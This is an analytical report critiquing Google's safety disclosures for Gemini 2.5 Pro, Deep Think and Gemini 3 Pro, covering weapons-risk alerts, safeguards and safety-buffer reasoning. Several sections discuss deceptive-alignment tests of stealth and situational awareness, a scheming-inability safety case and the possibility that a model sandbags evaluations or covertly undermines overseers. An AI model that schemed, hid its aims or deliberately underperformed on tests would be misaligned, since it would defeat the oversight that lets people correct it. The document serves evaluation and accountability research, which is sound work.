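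Google's wording became more confident as the evidence became weaker. In May, when the score was 0.73, Google wrote that the model "likely" lacked the necessary abilities. In August, when the score was 0.96, it wrote that this was "highly likely". In the text of both cards, Google answered "Likely no" to whether the model had reached the level, but in the summary table it wrote "CCL not reached".

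### What the deception tests covered

The last risk area is deceptive alignment, for which Google tested two abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Stealth is the ability to pursue a hidden aim without alerting the model's overseers. Situational awareness is the ability to work out the model's own circumstances, such as how people have set it up and what limits they have placed on it, and then to act on that knowledge.

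| Model | Stealth challenges solved | Situational awareness challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |

For Deep Think, Google left out one stealth challenge that earlier models had solved and assumed that Deep Think could solve it too. On that assumption, the two models have the same stealth score. Gemini 3 Pro later got the same results as Deep Think, 1 of 4 and 3 of 11. So unlike several of the weapons benchmarks, these tests had not become too easy, and the low scores are more reassuring than anything Google could get from RE-Bench by then.

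Google published no pass mark for either set of challenges. The CCL refers to "enough" of both abilities, but Google doesn't say whether solving 4 of the 11 awareness challenges would be enough, or 8. In May it said that the model had not reached an alert threshold in this area, but didn't say what the threshold was. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it did not link these tests and levels to "explicit risk acceptance criteria" because research on them was at an early stage. It seems to have had no firm rule in the spring either.

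The cards also don't state how often a model must succeed for Google to count a challenge as solved. The standard was evidently stricter than in the hacking tests, where one success in up to 50 attempts was enough. In 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once on three of the awareness challenges, but Google counted only two as solved. On stealth, its success rates were "low" on three challenges and about 35% and 45% on the other two, which Google describes as similar to human performance.

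A stricter standard makes some sense for stealth, because a model caught on its first attempt may not get another, but Google doesn't give this reason. Since doubt alone is enough for a model to reach this CCL, a model that fools its overseer even occasionally deserves a closer look.

Google reported no separate tests for the higher of the two deception CCLs, which assumes that people are monitoring the model's written reasoning. It reasoned that a model below the lower level must also be below the higher one. That follows from the definitions, so Google's conclusion about both levels depends on its assessment of the lower one.

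In the later version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind defines its levels for both research and misalignment risks by a model's machine learning research ability. How it sets the research threshold now also affects its judgement about human control.

### A more explicit argument, and what reviewers found missing

By 9 May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a paper that gives much more of the reasoning than the card does. It is a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argue that a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and that the tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

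This argument explains how Google combines the two sets of results, which the card leaves unclear. By this reasoning, a model with excellent stealth would still be safe if it lacked situational awareness. Critics can dispute that both abilities are necessary, or that the tests show the model lacks them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI was incapable of scheming. Six reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months, using a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument clearly, naming some of the objections that could defeat it, and publishing the tests for others to use. They called the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing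 a leading AI model.

Even so, they could not establish some basic facts:

- The paper does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- They could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5, or had written it only as research.
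- It covers "internal deployment", but does not specify whether that means use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nor does it specify whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with tools and memory.

The reviewers also thought the evidence was too weak for two important steps. To show that a model would need exceptional stealth, the safety case relies on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind describes its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They gave two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than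 $460 million in 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case meets their definition. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, whereas the safety case is about a model acting on purpose. But it shows that ordinary checks can miss a single harmful change, and a model trying to cause harm might need only one.

The other weak step is the inference from test results to what the model can do in real use. The reviewers found that the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the abilities on these tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggests. Google DeepMind had also not shown that the model wasn't deliberately doing badly, known as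 sandbagging. Sandbagging is possible in any test, but it is a particular concern here because a model capable of deceiving its overseers might do so during testing.

Barrett and colleagues held the paper to the standard for a real release decision, and set out to show that the model was unsafe. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind. Some of their criticisms would be too harsh if the paper were only research, but it is also the fullest public account of why Google thought the model could not undermine human control, and the model card refers readers to it.

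They also asked for a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, which the card lacks in every risk area. Such a statement matters more here because Google has commercial reasons to build some of the abilities in question. An assistant that understands its own situation and can plan around obstacles is more useful, so Google's product work tends to undermine its safety case.

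## What did Google report about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think?

On 1 August 2025, about six weeks after its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a more capable version of the model, and published its model card the same day. Google reported in the card that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. It said it could not yet tell whether Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself.

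### How Deep Think works and who could use it

Deep Think spends more time and computing power on each answer than Gemini 2.5 Pro normally does. It follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, then revises or combines them before replying. Google says in its launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), that it also trained the model to make good use of the extra time.

Google reported a large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Google ran its full set of framework tests because of what it called "exceptional differences" from the earlier 2.5 Pro models.

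Google held Deep Think back after previewing it in May, saying it was "taking extra time" to run more frontier safety tests and consult safety experts. In August it offered the model only to subscribers to its most expensive plan, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*, and limited them to a fixed number of prompts a day.

Google also gave a small group of mathematicians and academics a slower version that had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad and can work on one problem for hours. Google doesn't mention that version in the model card, so readers can't tell whether the safety tests covered it.

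Google published Deep Think's framework results on launch day, after taking about a month to publish any for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people had to open the model card to learn about the warning. In the launch post, Google says that Deep Think refuses harmless requests more often than 2.5 Pro. On severe risks, it says only that it is "taking a deeper look", including safety tests and planned protections for critical capability levels.

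### What the weapons finding means

Google judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift 1, the weapons level it had also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against, because the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages". Google did not decide whether the model had reached the level itself. Its summary table lists the weapons level as "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached; proactive mitigations in place" and the other six levels, in hacking, AI research and deception, as "CCL not reached".

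Google therefore did not report whether Deep Think had crossed a CCL. Later in the card, it writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached CBRN Uplift 1. It released the model with extra safeguards as a precaution.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, the alert threshold only warns that a model may soon reach a critical capability level (CCL), but press coverage blurred this distinction. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* says that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which sounds like a CCL. The article then says that Deep Think "may have reached" the alert threshold, although Google had said that it did reach it. It also explains the alert in words close to Google's definition of the CCL, so readers could easily confuse the two.

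In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute lists Google's weapons result as below the alert threshold. That is correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it assessed, but it does not cover Deep Think, which Google had been selling access to for three months by then.

The weapons alert was more serious than the hacking alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off in the spring, when Google still placed that model below the CCL. Google had written in its reports on 2.5 Pro that it set its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, so it should have been easy to tell that a model that had only just reached a threshold was still below the CCL. Google couldn't tell this for Deep Think, so either the model had gone well past the threshold or Google had no reliable way to measure how far it was from the CCL.

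### The fifteen experts

Google repeated the weapons tests it had used on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on all six sets of multiple-choice questions, but Google again gives no scores in its text. The alert came mainly from a new exercise. Google had eight of its own experts and seven outside experts red-team the model by working through an attack from the point of view of someone with few resources. For this exercise, Google chose the scenarios where its routine tests had already shown early signs of concern.

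Google then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. Google reports that the experts saw "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of an attack. It says this assessment, combined with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason for the alert.

These questions are closer to the definition of the CCL than anything Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A multiple-choice score measures what a model knows, while the specialists surveyed judged whether that knowledge would help an attacker succeed. Their answers were still estimates of how a novice would fare. Google did not have novices attempt the work with and without the model.

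Google published neither the estimates nor how much the experts disagreed, and an average could hide large differences. If all 15 experts thought the model doubled an attacker's chances, the average multiplier would be 2. If ten thought it made no difference and five thought it multiplied the chances by ten, the average would be 4. Google's summary is consistent with either panel. Google also didn't say whether its own staff gave lower estimates than the outsiders.

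Google says that the experts disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model, but it doesn't say by how much. That starting likelihood affects what their answers mean, because doubling a chance of 1 in 10,000 adds very little risk, while doubling a chance of 1 in 50 adds a lot.

Substantial help with some parts of an attack also doesn't show whether the model substantially helps with the whole. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and a novice with a search engine has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the model doubles the chance at two of the stages, the overall chance rises to 0.3³ × 0.6², or about 1%, four times as high. But if one stage requires a restricted material that the novice can't obtain, the overall chance remains zero. Google cites obstacles of this kind in the card, including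 restricted tools and materials and the need for specialised skills. It had good reason to leave the CCL question open, but it gave readers no way to tell which of these cases was closer to the truth.

The threshold for the alert is also unclear. A developer can set a number in advance for a test with a score, but Google combined a survey with "general capabilities", which it doesn't define, and doesn't say how much each counted. The alert looks like an overall judgement that Google made after seeing the results. Google also doesn't say whether the experts could use the model with Google Search and code execution, both of which Deep Think uses automatically in the app.

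### What changed between June and August?

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Deep Think, August |
|---|---|---|
| Help compared with web searches | "Incremental" | "Substantial" in some parts of an attack |
| Answers to Google's open-ended questions | Often detailed and accurate, and in some areas potentially actionable | Often more detailed, sometimes more accurate, and in some areas also "practically realistic" |
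| Progress through the bottleneck steps | Not consistent or complete | Not consistent or complete |
| Survey of experts after red-teaming | None reported | 15 experts |
| Outside testers' view | Too general or too thin to act on | Sometimes actionable, with errors that only an expert would notice (interim) |
| Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CCL | Not reached | Undecided |

Google reported in nearly the same words that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Deep Think "consistently or completely" got a user through all the bottleneck steps. This was its main reason for placing Gemini 2.5 Pro below the CCL in June, but in August it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL.

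Google may have had good reason to change its mind. Once experts had told it that the model gave substantial help at some steps, the model's failure at others was no longer enough reassurance. But relying on such failures was also a weakness in the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google accepted this in August, it should also have explained why its verdict on that model still stood.

The evidence suggests the model had improved. The experts asked Deep Think the same open-ended questions as earlier models and often got better answers. The outside testers, who use their own methods, also found Deep Think more useful than Gemini 2.5 Pro's testers had found that model.

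But the testing had changed as well. Google says its evolving process had "enhanced our ability to identify areas of significant uplift", and that it "additionally" did the red-teaming for Deep Think. The 15 experts might therefore have reported substantial uplift from Gemini 2.5 Pro if Google had asked them about it in the spring. Google could have checked by having them work through the same scenarios with both models, but it doesn't report doing so. The answer matters because far more people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro than Deep Think.

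Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, writes that the companies claimed their previous models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous capabilities, but "certainly didn't show that". Deep Think shows that the weapons result could change within weeks, though it doesn't prove that Google was wrong about 2.5 Pro. This also bears on Google's assumption that capability grows smoothly between tests.

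### The safeguards

Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities. For Deep Think, it had to argue that its protections would be enough even if the model had them. Internal and external specialists first worked out which steps in an attack are both complex and essential. Google then described its protections in general terms:

| Type of safeguard | What Google discloses | What it leaves out |
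|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous answers | Measures in the model and in the system around it, which Google can update quickly | How they work, and how many dangerous requests still succeed |
| Monitoring use | Software flags possible misuse, and people then review it, including weapons specialists | How much use the monitoring covers, and how long a review takes |
| Acting against accounts | Google can limit or disable an account after human review | What counts as serious enough |
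| Testing the safeguards | Teams keep trying to get past them, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions | Who the testers were, how long they spent and how often they succeeded |
| Protecting the model from theft | Security in line with level 2 of a scale by the research organisation RAND | Evidence that Google meets that level |

The monitoring happens offline, so a user may already have an answer by the time anyone reviews the request. Google says this allows it to use slower but more powerful checks. It also argues that making a weapon takes a long time and would require many conversations with the model, which would give it many chances to notice. That argument is reasonable for someone who relies on the model from beginning to end, but weaker for someone who needs help with a single bottleneck, because then the blocking has to work immediately.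 The most useful figure would therefore be how often the blocking fails, which Google doesn't report.

Google ran its capability tests without the new safeguards, so the alert reflects what the model can do without them. Google was less clear about its own weapons tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it didn't say whether any safeguards were active. It still doesn't say whether it also removed refusals from the model's ordinary safety training. These refusals could have lowered the experts' estimates, especially as Deep Think refuses more often than 2.5 Pro does. The tested version also differed slightly from the released one, though Google believes this made no meaningful difference.

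Google describes the blocking as protection for Deep Think. It doesn't say whether it added the same measures to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The unpublished safety case

Google wrote a safety case for Deep Think, based on the new safeguards and red-teaming results, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before the launch. The framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a misuse CCL, and Google had not concluded that Deep Think had.

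A sound safety case would explain why Google could release Deep Think before settling whether it had reached the CCL, since the answer matters less if the safeguards are strong enough for a model at that level. But the release decision then depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and Google did not publish its argument that they work. The council that reviewed the argument also makes Google DeepMind's release decisions, and Google doesn't mention an outside reviewer.

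Google says it is withholding the details of its threat models (its scenarios for how an attack might happen) to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, but it doesn't explain why Google left out how much risk it considered acceptable or the results of its attempts to break the safeguards. Outside reviewers found undefined terms and weak steps in the safety case on deception that Google DeepMind had published in the spring, but nobody outside the company could examine the weapons argument in the same way.

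### Outside testing at the time of release

Google again hired independent groups to test the model for weapons risks, and their work was unfinished at launch. In interim results, they found that Deep Think was good at breaking down complex questions, planned better than before and sometimes gave specific, actionable help. Its answers also varied and occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Those mistakes are fairly reassuring, because a novice might follow a wrong instruction without realising it. The groups' summary combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so it gives no separate result for chemical weapons, which Google's own open-ended questions do not cover.

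Google compares this work to "an external audit". The groups choose their own methods, as auditors might, but auditors normally sign their findings. Google doesn't name the groups and publishes only its own summary of their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the same practice in Google's later report on Gemini 3 Pro. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. Deep Think's testers could likewise have confirmed that their interim results gave them no reason to oppose the launch.

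### Did the card improve on the earlier ones?

In an assessment published on 27 August, Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities but were safe to offer because of safeguards. (Google refers to CBRN weapons in general, but he suspects it mostly means biology.) He called the safeguards "load-bearing" because the companies' safety claims would fail without them.

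He found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that the safeguards were robust, though not a complete safety case. He thought Google's card included "almost no information" of this kind and did not even specify that Google uses classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) to block bad answers. This is a little harsh, since Google does explain its monitoring and lists the kinds of protection it uses. But he is right about the evidence, because the card reports no results from testing the safeguards.

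He thinks Google's security standard is too low, though he finds its claim to meet RAND's level 2 "totally credible". Google's framework requires only that level at this CCL, but he thinks current models need level 3 because criminals might steal a model and publish it. Anyone could then run it without Google's filters, monitoring or power to close accounts, so weak security would undermine all the other safeguards.

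Stein-Perlman thinks AI poses larger dangers than misuse through a company's own service. He argues that a company only has to avoid adding to what people can already get from other models, including those that anyone can download. On that view, gaps in Deep Think's safeguards would do limited harm by themselves. He is more worried that companies that share so little now will be no more open when their models are far more dangerous.

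The card was still an improvement on the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published it on release day, admitted that it didn't know whether the model had reached a CCL, and acted on that doubt instead of waiting for proof. In a comment under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman had written that he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much. Deep Think is at least a partial exception, because Google took extra time for tests and released the model with more protection. Google describes the protections as "planned", so it may have prepared them before the results came in, but an early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare.

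Outsiders could not check the alert, but it is easier to believe than Google's verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had little to gain from announcing that its new product might help someone build a weapon. Google did have a commercial interest in its other main judgement, that the safeguards made the model safe enough to sell. Its own council approved that judgement, and the company kept the supporting evidence to itself.

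## Can tests of one model clear the models that follow it?

In its June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google predicted that models it developed before its next regular round of tests were "unlikely to reach" a critical capability level (CCL), except in one area of hacking. Forty-five days later it released Deep Think and could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL for weapons. Google had used the same reasoning at least twice that spring to argue that a new version of Gemini was safe.

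### The rule in the May card

Google explained in the May card that it sets each alert threshold far enough below the CCL that it "can assume" models it develops before the next regular tests "will not reach that CCL" if the tested model stays under the threshold. In June, Google softened this to "unlikely".

The rule saves a lot of work because one round of tests can cover several versions of a model. Google released three versions of 2.5 Pro between 25 March and 5 June, and a full round takes specialists, outside experts and dozens of attempts at each challenge.

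The rule allows models to cross an alert threshold, provided Google's tests catch a model between the threshold and the CCL. By Google's account, this happened with hacking. The tests of Gemini 2.0 gave no reason to expect a model at the CCL, and the next round found 2.5 Pro above the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1 but below the CCL.

### How large a gap is large enough?

Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, with the alert threshold at 60 and the CCL at 80. A model that scores 59 doesn't trigger the alert, so under the rule its result clears its successors. But those successors stay below the CCL only if scores rise by less than 21 points before the next tests.

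| Score at the last test | Gain before the next test | Successor's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 10 | 69 | The next tests set off the alert in time |
| 59 | 21 | 80 | A model reaches the CCL before Google tests again |
| 40 | 21 | 61 | The next tests set off the alert in time |

Small gains also add up. If the developer releases three updates, each eight points better than the last, the third scores 83, although no single update looked like a large gain. Weak testing can also make the gap look larger than it is. If the first model could have scored 69 with better tools, a later model needs to gain only 11 points to reach the CCL.

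The pace of progress determines how long a clearance lasts. A 21-point gap closes in seven months at three points a month, and in three and a half months at six.

To check one of Google's clearances, a reader would need the alert threshold, the score that corresponds to the CCL, and the likely gain before the next tests. Google published none of these, nor the date of the next tests. It said only that the thresholds were "significantly below" the CCLs.

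Google DeepMind was more specific in 2024. In a footnote to version 1.0 of the framework, it wrote that it would choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. It planned to test at the same intervals, so the buffer would cover the gap between tests. Outsiders could not have measured effective compute, but they could have asked whether Google had kept to the schedule. Google dropped both figures from version 2.0, in which Google DeepMind says that it may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate.

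### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google first applied the rule to the March release. In the May card, Google writes that testing Gemini 2.0 had given it "confidence" that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below every CCL.

Google has never dated its framework tests of 2.5 Pro, so it is not known whether the company also had results for that model on 25 March. In the May card, Google says it updated the March model's deception results using new versions of the tests, so it probably produced those figures weeks after the release, though it may have run the older versions beforehand. If Google had no results for 2.5 Pro in March, its tests of Gemini 2.0 were its only framework evidence that the model was safe to release.

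Outsiders could hardly have checked that evidence. According to Thomas Woodside, Google's last published results on dangerous capabilities dated from June 2024, before Gemini 2.0 existed. A partial exception came in March 2025, when Rodriguez and colleagues published hacking results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that model is smaller than 2.0 Pro, and they gave no alert threshold. In the spring model card, published after the release, Google compared 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Pro on some of the tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list on its website, has entries for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, last updated in April 2025, but none for 2.0 Pro.

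Google says it had "significantly improved" its deception tests since it tested Gemini 2.0, so the old and new results cannot be compared to measure how much the models gained from one generation to the next, and the rule depends on that measurement. The older tests were also weaker by Google's own account, yet Google's confidence about 2.5 covered deception too.

Google also changed how it described the difference between 2.5 Pro and 2.0. In the April card, it called 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series", which suggests a modest change that tests of 2.0 might cover. In June, Google said it had run its full set of tests because 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. Running them was cautious, but if the improvements were large enough to call for new tests, they were also a reason not to rely on the old ones for a public release.

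### From the March version to the May version

The second clearance is easier to defend. For the 05-06 version, Google repeated only the key skills hacking tests. The card's summary table lists "N/A" for that version under weapons, AI research and deception. Google reasoned that the 05-06 version was unlikely to reach a CCL in those areas because the 03-25 version had stayed under the alert thresholds.

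The two versions came only six weeks apart and scored similarly on ordinary benchmarks. The newer model did slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam (17.8% against 18.8%) and on a 2025 mathematics competition (83.0% against 86.7%). It improved mainly at coding, where its score on one benchmark rose from 70.4% to 75.6%.

Google did not repeat RE-Bench, the AI research test, for which coding ability matters. The 03-25 version had scored 0.73. If that had risen in proportion to the coding score, it would have reached about 0.78, still well below a threshold that Google says it set above human performance. This rough estimate suggests the clearance was sound in that area. The outside groups also tested the 05-06 version for weapons, hacking and deception risks, so it had more scrutiny than the May card shows.

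Google was still relying on its March deception tests in June. It applied its verdict to every version "up to version 06-17" but had run the deception tests only on version 03-25, so one round of tests covered the 05-06 and 06-05 versions and the final release. Google doesn't mention this in its deception verdict, and readers have to compare version numbers to notice it.

### The case for continuity

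In the May card, Google refers readers to a paper by its own researchers for the assumption behind the rule. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data. They call this approximate continuity. Growth could still be abrupt over time. They think AI might one day automate AI research, and capabilities could then leap within months because research effort had leapt too.

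Google's rule covers the time from one "regular" round of tests to the next. If Google's computing power and research effort grow a great deal between two rounds, a large gain in ability is consistent with continuity. The paper therefore supports the rule only if the next tests come before those inputs have grown much. Version 1.0 of the framework met that condition by tying the tests to effective compute, but version 2.0 has no such link.

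Shah and colleagues give four reasons to expect continuity:

- Sudden leaps are rare in the history of technology. One search found several that equalled more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but few for the number of technologies it covered. When thousands of people work on a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves other parts holding back the whole.
- Broad AI benchmarks are fairly predictable. In one study, forecasts for models trained with ten times the computing power were wrong by at most 20 percentage points.
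- Scores on narrow tasks sometimes jump, but usually by less than 50 points. The authors found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90%, and these involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.
- They find the specific arguments for future leaps unconvincing, including the idea that a model might gain many abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough.

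Shah and colleagues judge the evidence "relatively robust" but list several caveats. People outside the company might discover a better way to prompt or equip a model that is already public, suddenly giving its users abilities that nobody had tested. A new training method might also bring a leap, though they consider this unlikely. Some researchers have shown that apparent jumps disappear under a smoother measure, but Shah and colleagues warn that this may be hindsight, since people tend to find such a measure only after the jump.

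Shah and colleagues also accept that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. In the invented example, where the alert is at 60 and the CCL at 80, an error of 20 points would use up the whole gap. Google's tests for weapons and hacking are narrower than the benchmarks in that study, and Shah and colleagues note that scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable. They give good reasons for having a margin but no method for working out how wide it should be.

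### The case against relying on it

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, criticise this use of safety margins and name Google's framework as an example. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Developers who rely on a margin assume that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart give two ways this assumption could fail. The gap could be smaller than the developer thinks, so a model crosses it between two rounds of tests. Or the warning sign and the dangerous ability could appear together, for instance because a better way of using the model improves both.

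Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), asked developers to state and defend the assumptions behind such margins. These include that the margin is large enough, that tests are frequent enough to catch the warning signs, and that the developer can accurately forecast how growing inputs will affect abilities. In its model card, published about six months later, Google names the assumption and refers to a defence, but gives no figures for the margin, the test frequency or the forecast.

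The two sides disagree mainly about how much smooth progress in the past proves. Shah and colleagues take a long record of few leaps as a reason to expect few more. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody can guarantee the order in which abilities will appear. A guarantee is a very high standard, since Google claims only that a leap is unlikely. Their argument also rests on how a margin could fail rather than on cases in which one did.

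They distinguish risks by when harm could occur. If a model suddenly becomes good at helping people build weapons, thorough tests before release can still catch it, so a failed forecast does limited harm. But a model that tried to undermine human control could do damage while the company was still training it or using it internally. A wrong forecast is therefore more serious for deception, the area in which Google relied longest on a single round of tests.

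### Deep Think as a test of the assumption

Google's record on weapons provides a partial check. In spring 2025, Google placed the 03-25 version below the alert threshold. By 1 August, it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL. In the invented numbers, a model that scored at most 59 was followed, about four months after its release, by one that might have scored 80.

This has two possible explanations. Deep Think may really have been much better than 2.5 Pro, which would mean Google's models can cross most or all of the gap within a few months. Or the spring tests may have underestimated 2.5 Pro, since Google added a survey of 15 experts only for Deep Think. In that case the jump was smaller, but 2.5 Pro had been nearer the CCL than Google believed, and using its results to clear later models was less safe than it looked. Either explanation is bad for the rule, and Google's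 published evidence doesn't settle which is right.

The assumption has still not been refuted, because Google has not concluded that Deep Think reached the CCL. Google also tested Deep Think in full under its rule for exceptional jumps in ability, rather than relying on the spring results to release it.

The improvement was also uneven. Google found no substantial gain on its older hacking tests and roughly similar results on RE-Bench and deception. Shah and colleagues say their approach can tolerate a surprise if it is confined to a narrow ability. They also caution that later training can add a lot of ability with little compute, and this applies to Deep Think, which Google trained with "novel reinforcement learning techniques".

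Google's safeguard against a failed forecast is its rule for exceptional jumps, which works only if someone notices the jump before testing for it. The jump was easy to notice with Deep Think, which scored far above 2.5 Pro on public benchmarks. A version that improved mostly at virology might look ordinary on tests of mathematics and coding. Google does not define "exceptional" in the framework or either card.

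### Fine-tuned versions and faster progress

In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan described Kevin Bankston's worry that Google might not report separately on fine-tuned versions of its models. This also raises the question of whether those versions need their own tests. The continuity assumption is hard to apply to a version adapted for a purpose such as cybersecurity, because its developer is trying to produce a large gain in one narrow ability. If a family's main model scored 59 on the invented hacking test, a version trained on hacking might gain 21 points while its general abilities hardly changed.

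Version 1.0 of the framework partly covered this. It limited fine-tuning between tests to three months, and Google counted abilities that foreseeable fine-tuning could bring out. Google has since published separate cards for some specialised models, such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. That partly answers Bankston's concern about reporting, but a separate card does not guarantee separate framework tests.

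Capabilities have also been rising quickly. In June 2025, Google called its progress over the previous year "staggering", with a fivefold rise on one coding benchmark and a doubling on another. It also said developers were struggling to create hard enough tests in time. That is a problem for the rule because a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure further gains. On Google's own hard hacking challenges, the share solved rose from 33% for the 03-25 version to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro eight months later. Google changed some of the challenges in between, but that rise is almost three times a 20-point gap.

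In an April 2026 update to a September 2025 post, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some risk areas to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. A lower level gives Google earlier notice of a fast-rising ability if it tests often enough to catch a model between that level and the higher one.

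## Did Google deliver the fuller reporting it promised?

In spring 2025, while critics complained about the documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google made three promises about its reporting. It kept one on time, kept one in two stages and withdrew the third. Its later safety reports contain far more evidence than the 2025 model cards, but Google has mostly still not stated what results would change its conclusions.

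### The promises of spring 2025

| Promise | When Google made it | What Google published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, described as "forthcoming" | 2 April | A card without framework results on 16 April, and results by 9 May | Kept in two stages |
| A detailed technical report once per model family, after the family's full release | 16 April, repeated on 9 May | The Gemini 2.5 technical report on 17 June, the day of the full release | Kept |
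| Separate reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences", including one "coming soon" | 16 April, gone by 9 May | A section in the card by 9 May, then a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro in November | Not kept as written |

Google promised one technical report per model family, so its promise required nothing more after the June report, even though Deep Think set off the weapons alert six weeks later. The Deep Think card refers readers who want more detail to that report, which Google wrote before Deep Think's release. Readers therefore had only the short card to judge the alert by.

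By November 2025, Google had dropped the promise from the model card's opening note. The note in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) instead mentions extra information on training data, distribution and intended uses. Google put the results of the framework tests in a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro.

That report is the kind of document Google had promised in April 2025, but it came seven months later. The ten-page section that Google added to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card may have been the report it had called "coming soon". Even so, two or three documents at irregular intervals are not a regular series. On its safety page, Google DeepMind says the full results of its tests are in the safety reports listed there. A copy of the page from 29 July 2026 lists only the Gemini 3 Pro report, which was then eight months old.

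The 60 UK lawmakers who wrote to Google in August 2025 asked for a set timetable. In the reply that *Fortune* reported, Google defended its record but did not offer one.

### Version 3.0 of the framework

Google published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025, before it tested Gemini 3 Pro. The new version added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The definitions of several existing levels had also changed by the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report.

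| Level | Version 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro report |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Substantially raises a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber Uplift 1 | Cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Helps with such attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
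| Speeding up AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

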